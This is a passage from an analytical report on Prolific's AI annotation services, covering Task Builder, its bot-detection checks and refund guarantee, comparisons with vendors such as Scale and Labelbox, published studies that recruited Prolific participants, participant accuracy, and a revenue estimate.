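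The LLM check can't help with a job in which participants only choose A or B. Someone could paste both answers into a chatbot and click on the one it ranks higher. Asking for a written reason gives the check text to examine, but Prolific warns that the check works less well on very short answers and shouldn't be used where participants have to look things up, which rules out much fact-checking.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Prolific's bot check correctly classified all 250 submissions to a survey, which 125 people completed once each and five AI agents completed 25 times each. With only 125 agent runs, the true miss rate for those agents could still be around 2%, and other agents may behave differently. The test also used Qualtrics, a survey program, rather than Task Builder. Ordinary attention questions did much worse, with agents passing 68% of them and people 86%.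 Control pairs in a comparison job may have the same weakness, since an AI agent can easily recognise a plainly bad answer.

### The 100% Human Guarantee

In April 2026, Osbourne announced that Prolific would refund customers twice the cost of any participant flagged as an AI agent. The cost includes the reward, the fee and any VAT, so a company would get back $8.57 before VAT for a submission with a $3 reward. Prolific pays the refund in credits for future studies.

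Under Prolific's terms, the guarantee applies only if the customer hosts the study on Qualtrics and switches on the bot check, so a Task Builder job doesn't qualify. The check must also return its worst rating, "low authenticity". According to its help page, Prolific won't pay for a "mixed" rating, a flag from the LLM check or a customer's own evidence of AI use. Prolific therefore pays nothing for an agent that passes the check, so a low number of refunds wouldn't show that few agents took part.

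The guarantee covers fully autonomous agents, which Gordon says are a less common threat than people using chatbots to write their answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people who trade tips on getting into surveys for money, and whose answers can look like a bot's. The guarantee does not pay out when a human participant is careless or dishonest.

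### Which jobs suit which service

| Option | The customer's part | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-service, such as Prolific with Task Builder | Writes instructions, chooses participants, checks answers | Small or urgent jobs, public opinion, tests repeated for each release |
| Prolific's managed service | Agrees a brief and a price | Jobs that need Prolific's participants when the team is short of time |
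| Managed vendor, such as Scale, Surge or Appen | Agrees a specification and audits the results | Large, continuing jobs with long training or several rounds of review |
| Annotation software, such as Labelbox | Finds and manages the annotators | Confidential data, in-house experts, specialised labelling tools |

The 600-pair comparison suits self-service because it is short, needs only careful readers and may have to be repeated next month. Self-service is also better when the customer wants to know how different groups of people react, because the customer can choose the groups. Self-service works badly if nobody on the team has time to run a pilot, answer participants' questions and look into disagreements.

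A managed vendor makes more sense for a project such as labelling a million street scenes under a 60-page rulebook, where annotators need weeks of training and someone has to correct their mistakes. It can also be the better choice when a customer needs more languages. Prolific's guide lists more than 235 for Appen and just over 80 for Prolific. For unusual work in several stages, the guide suggests Invisible Technologies, which assigns a dedicated team. Prolific's managed service falls between these options, and White suggested that a customer could use it for a trial project before running later ones itself.

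Labelbox is the natural choice for a hospital whose own radiologists will mark tumours on scans that can't leave its control, because the hospital already has the experts and mainly needs tools. Labelbox also has a marketplace of annotators for customers who need more people. Encord sells similar software, and Scale's Studio offers some of the same functions.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers set their own pay rates, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Fehler had recommended it for cheap, simple labelling, so there is now one fewer option for very small budgets. In June, Osbourne asked Prolific's customers to refer researchers who still used Mechanical Turk, citing a preprint that put the cost of a high-quality respondent at $93.33 on Mechanical Turk and $5.68 on Prolific. Those figures are for surveys, so they don't show what a correct label would cost on either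 platform.

A buyer undecided between two suppliers can send both the same 100 items, including some with known answers, and compare the cost per correct label. If one supplier charges $1.00 per label and gets 80% right, each correct label costs $1.25. If the other charges $1.15 and gets 95% right, each correct label costs slightly less, about $1.21, and there are only 5 errors to find per 100 labels instead of 20.

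## How customers have used and received the tools

Nearly all the published praise for Prolific comes from customers who were happy with the company, or with the people they recruited there, but had not used Task Builder. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to name Task Builder as the tool its participants worked in, and no named customer seems to have described a job done with it.

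Published studies are outsiders' best evidence of how AI teams use Prolific's participants and which tools the teams give them, because the studies describe their methods.

### Studies that recruited through Prolific

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether people and an AI model together answer questions better than either does alone. They recruited 424 fact-checkers from the AI taskers pool at £15 an hour. Each person answered about 18 questions in 53 minutes and rated their confidence in each answer. The team excluded only four people. Prolific built the pool for this kind of work, but the participants did it in Gorilla, an outside program for running online experiments.

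For *Reading between the Lines* (2025), Saha, Pandey and colleagues asked 50 people in India, Mexico and the United States to mark the parts of English book reviews that they didn't understand. A pilot with 13 Prolific participants used Google Forms, which is poorly suited to marking words in a text. For the main study, the team switched to Label Studio, an outside annotation tool. They ran several copies, each with its own login, and gave out the logins through Prolific. They removed 93 of the 761 responses because they were contradictory, for example when someone claimed to understand everything but still marked passages.

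Other teams used ordinary form and survey programs. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 35 annotators used Fillout, an online form builder, to compare conversations with human and AI tutors. In *Beyond Screenshots* (2026), 300 participants each used Qualtrics to describe ten animations from app interfaces.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) is the study most like the 600-pair chatbot comparison. Its 428 annotators saw two AI-generated interfaces for the same request and chose the better one or declared a tie, with three people judging each pair. They were native English speakers in the United States with degrees, jobs and more than 1,000 completed tasks, and they earned $16 an hour. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.525, which gives developers a rough idea of how much experienced annotators agree on matters of taste.

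### Customers' accounts

Prolific publishes case studies of satisfied customers. The most informative is about Ai2, a non-profit AI lab, because it covers large annotation jobs and quotes staff by name. *How Ai2 builds breakthrough AI faster with quality human data from Prolific* (Denison, 2025) reports that the lab now gets pilot data within hours and full datasets within a week. Its researchers recruit AI taskers, use Taskflow to send them to task pages outside Prolific, and approve thousands of submissions through the API. *Molmo2* (2026), Ai2's paper on a model that understands video, shows purpose-built pages on which crowdworkers caption clips and point to objects. Denison doesn't name the model but describes very similar work.

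Layer 6, an AI research group owned by Canada's TD Bank, removed two or three of its more than 1,000 participants for low accuracy, according to Prolific. Jesse Cresswell, a researcher at Layer 6, called recruitment "extremely fast". The group ran its own code for the task.

Two larger customers are anonymous, which makes their results harder to check. *How a leading AI company accelerated factuality testing by 10x with Prolific* (Denison, 2025) reports that one of them collected 180,000 factuality evaluations from more than 1,000 AI taskers in three months. At 20 to 60 minutes each, the evaluations took between 60,000 and 180,000 hours. The customer used Prolific's managed service and connected it to its own data platform. The "10x" in the title is a loose estimate because it compares a turnaround of "days and weeks" with one of 24 to 48 hours.

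The other anonymous customer gathered nearly 100,000 submissions from 7,200 people, who judged whether translated speech kept its emotional tone in Spanish, Japanese and Amharic. *Leading AI company sources 7,200 skilled taskers for multilingual emotional evaluation* (Denison, 2025) doesn't name the annotation tool. The customer probably used an outside tool, because Task Builder still handled only text when the case study appeared in October 2025.

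In June 2026, the customer stories on Task Builder's product page, which featured Shovels, Carnegie Mellon University and Asana, were about other tools. Shovels, which analyses American building permits, had people from the construction industry label permits in Argilla, according to Prolific's *How Shovels found high-skilled annotators for data labeling* (2024). The labellers disagreed so much in the first study that Shovels rewrote its categories, and the labellers then became more consistent. At Carnegie Mellon, more than 90 professional illustrators worked with an image generator in software that the researchers had built (Prolific, 2024). Both stories are older than Task Builder. The Asana story praises Prolific's screening of participants for research on the future of work.

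Prolific's direct statements about Task Builder give even less detail. In March 2025, Haycraft Mee wrote that it was "already powering evaluations at scale" but named no customer. *5 examples of successful AI tasks built on Prolific* (Banks, 2025) mentions Task Builder in two examples, on checking AI-written articles and AI translations, but both describe what a team could do and give no results.

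### Why customers keep their own interface

For most of these jobs, Task Builder couldn't show participants what the customer needed. *Beyond Screenshots* appeared four months before Prolific announced the video player. Prolific's documentation still lists no question type that lets someone highlight words in a passage or click on an object in a video, so Saha and colleagues and Ai2 would probably still need another tool. In part of Xu and colleagues' experiment, an AI model split each question into smaller ones, and participants answered those it was unsure about. Gorilla also suited this part better than Task Builder, whose single-page design is awkward when each question has different parts.

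A team with a working annotation program has little to gain from switching to Prolific's, and Prolific doesn't press it to. In *Train AI models with multimodal data from real people*, the company tells customers, "Don't learn new tools. Use the ones you know." It also says that many of its customers use custom or third-party tools and presents Task Builder as an alternative.

Some customers may not know that Task Builder exists. *In Crowd Veritas*, a work on using crowds to fight misinformation, describes Prolific as having no built-in interface for designing tasks. The work was published in June 2025, three months after every customer got access to Task Builder, though the passage may have been written earlier. Lack of awareness can't explain Ai2's choice, since its researchers say Prolific's staff regularly suggest new features to them.

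The technical explanation fits *Educators' Perceptions* poorly, because the team chose Fillout even though tutoring conversations are text, which Task Builder could display from the start. However, the team may have collected its data before Task Builder was open to everyone. The evidence against the explanation would be stronger if customers tried Task Builder on a suitable job and then went back to their old tool, or if several simple side-by-side comparisons in 2027 still used Qualtrics and Gorilla.

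The tools may be used more than the lack of papers suggests. Few studies that used the display options from the summer of 2026 would be published yet. Researchers also often say where they found participants without naming the software, and companies testing unreleased models may publish nothing.

### How well the participants did

The best outside test of Prolific's participants on annotation comes from a competitor, Rapidata, which recruits annotators through advertisements in apps. *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026) describes how the company gave the same 300 questions to its own annotators and to Prolific's participants. Each question asked which of two pictures matched a line of text. On Prolific, 150 people answered 20 questions each, so every question got ten answers, and 98.0% of the answers were correct, compared with 91.6% for Rapidata's annotators. Rapidata had no reason to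 exaggerate a rival's accuracy, and it published the data.

Rapidata was much cheaper, at $4 per 1,000 answers against Prolific's $76. Its crowd was less accurate, so it needed seven answers per question to make at least 99.5% of the final labels correct, while Prolific needed three. Rapidata still cost about an eighth as much, at $28 per 1,000 labels against $228. But Teikari paid Prolific's participants £19.40 an hour, more than double Prolific's recommended minimum of £9. At £9, Prolific's answers would have cost about $35 per 1,000, if people had worked equally well for less.

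Teikari also counted about 16 hours of engineering against Prolific, mostly for building and hosting a web page, and wrote that the interface is the customer's responsibility. By the time the article appeared in August 2026, Task Builder could probably have shown these questions through the API, so customers with similar jobs should not need to spend those 16 hours.

Those questions were easy, and results on harder ones were weaker. On one set of factual questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, individual AI taskers were right 58.5% of the time and the majority answer was right 69.4% of the time. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 86.7%. The improvement from taking the majority answer is a good reason to pay for three judges. The model's higher score is a reason for caution about using fact-checkers' answers as the standard for a stronger model. Participants beat the model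 at spotting deception in one set of 60 dialogues, but by only one question.

Participants may also use AI themselves. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched ChatGPT conversations to the periods when people had Prolific studies open, and used an AI model to classify their requests. It found that such help was rare and highly concentrated, which fits Prolific's own low estimate, but the method can't detect help from other chatbots. The study also found that customers routinely approved the AI-assisted work. This weakens the common safeguard of selecting people by approval rate, which Shovels and *Generative Interfaces* both used, because someone can keep a high rate while pasting in a chatbot's answers if nobody notices.

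### Reviews by customers

The research firm AIMultiple has looked at reviews of Prolific on the software review sites G2, TrustRadius and Capterra. Most of the reviews were about research services. Dilmegani's *Top 3 Prolific Alternatives in 2026* concluded in November 2025 that Prolific's AI services might not be widely popular with its customers. The April 2026 version says that adoption for AI training data "appears lower than that of competitors". Reviewers praised Prolific's customer support and complained that custom quotas by place and demographic group were difficult to set.

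AIMultiple has a commercial interest in such comparisons. It ranks companies by their number of reviews, except for sponsors, which it lists first. The article's first recommendation is LXT, which owns Clickworker, and AIMultiple praises LXT for publishing more about its crowd than Prolific does. LXT may be a sponsor.

The observation about reviews is probably accurate, but it is weak evidence of current demand. Prolific served researchers for years before it sold AI tools, so old reviews would be mostly about research even if every new customer were an AI company. AI labs also have reasons to keep quiet about their suppliers, as Prolific's two anonymous case studies show.

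G2's *Prolific Features* lists image segmentation and automatic pre-labelling among many other features, but Task Builder's documentation lists neither. The G2 entries appear to be standard ones for its software categories and could mislead someone choosing a tool.

### What participants report

Participants rate Prolific well overall. Dilmegani reports a Trustpilot score of 4.4 out of 5 from 1,816 reviews, the same as Clickworker's and far above Appen's 1.3. The November and April versions give the same numbers, so they were already months old in April. Prolific's *Get paid to train cutting edge AI models* quotes participants who find AI studies fun and interesting, but the company chose the quotations.

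Users of the British forum MoneySavingExpert describe AI studies in more detail. They report problems that could affect data collected with any tool, though none of them mentions Task Builder and the posts are too few to show how common the problems are.

A participant in the thread *Prolific Academic Survey Alerts* reported that two 50-minute studies took well over an hour after one customer began to require written justifications. The participant came within two or three minutes of timing out on one of them and rushed the last sections. In a Task Builder job, participants could similarly rush the pairs at the end of a long task group.

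Faulty instructions may do more damage. One participant reported that two examples in a tutorial were plainly wrong. Another, who had seen many such tutorials, had decided to give the scores the customer seemed to want and put honest opinions in the text boxes. If several participants do this, their agreement rises while their ratings become less informative. Customers can't detect this from Fleiss' kappa, but they can by reading the written reasons from a pilot.

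Warnings about quality may also push participants to guess what a customer wants to hear, though they have less reason to guess if the customer explains what went wrong. The participant who started the forum thread *'AI Videos Evaluation' studies on Prolific* liked the pay but kept getting identical messages about "quality issues", and got no reply after asking what was wrong. In October 2025, another forum user got a similar warning and knew the cause, which was misreading a prompt and picking the wrong video, but had no way to correct the answer.

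In July 2026, a platform fault put a very large number of studies on participants' dashboards at once, and many of them didn't work, according to Prolific's *Known issue (July 2026)* (2026). Prolific said that speed warnings and timeouts from the incident wouldn't count against participants, and that it would turn rejections into returns, which carry no penalty. Data from that month is worth checking for missing submissions and unusual completion times.

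### The revenue estimate

Sacra estimates in *Prolific*, its profile of the company, that Prolific reached $350 million in annualised revenue in April 2026. This figure scales up revenue from a short period to a full year, so it is equivalent to about $29 million a month and may differ from what Prolific earned over the previous twelve months. Sacra attributes the growth to commercial AI customers, the fee Prolific charges companies, and demand for neutral suppliers after Meta's investment in Scale. It doesn't explain how it reached the estimate or guarantee its accuracy.

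It is also unclear whether the figure includes participants' pay, which makes up about 70% of customer spending. If it excludes pay, customers were spending about $1.17 billion a year, and participants' share would cover 68 million hours of work at $12 an hour. If it includes pay, their share would cover about 20 million hours. Sacra puts the work done in 2025 at just over 8 million hours, so the figure probably includes pay, although higher rates for specialists would reduce the hours either way.

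Sacra's estimate covers the whole company, including academic surveys and managed projects, so it can't be used to measure demand for Task Builder. Sacra describes participants on the platform as completing tasks on external tools. Task Builder has no set-up cost or subscription, so a company using the platform directly pays the same percentage fee whether participants work in Task Builder or in Qualtrics. The number of Batches that customers publish each month and the share of customers who return to run another would be much better measures of demand, but Prolific doesn't appear to have published either.
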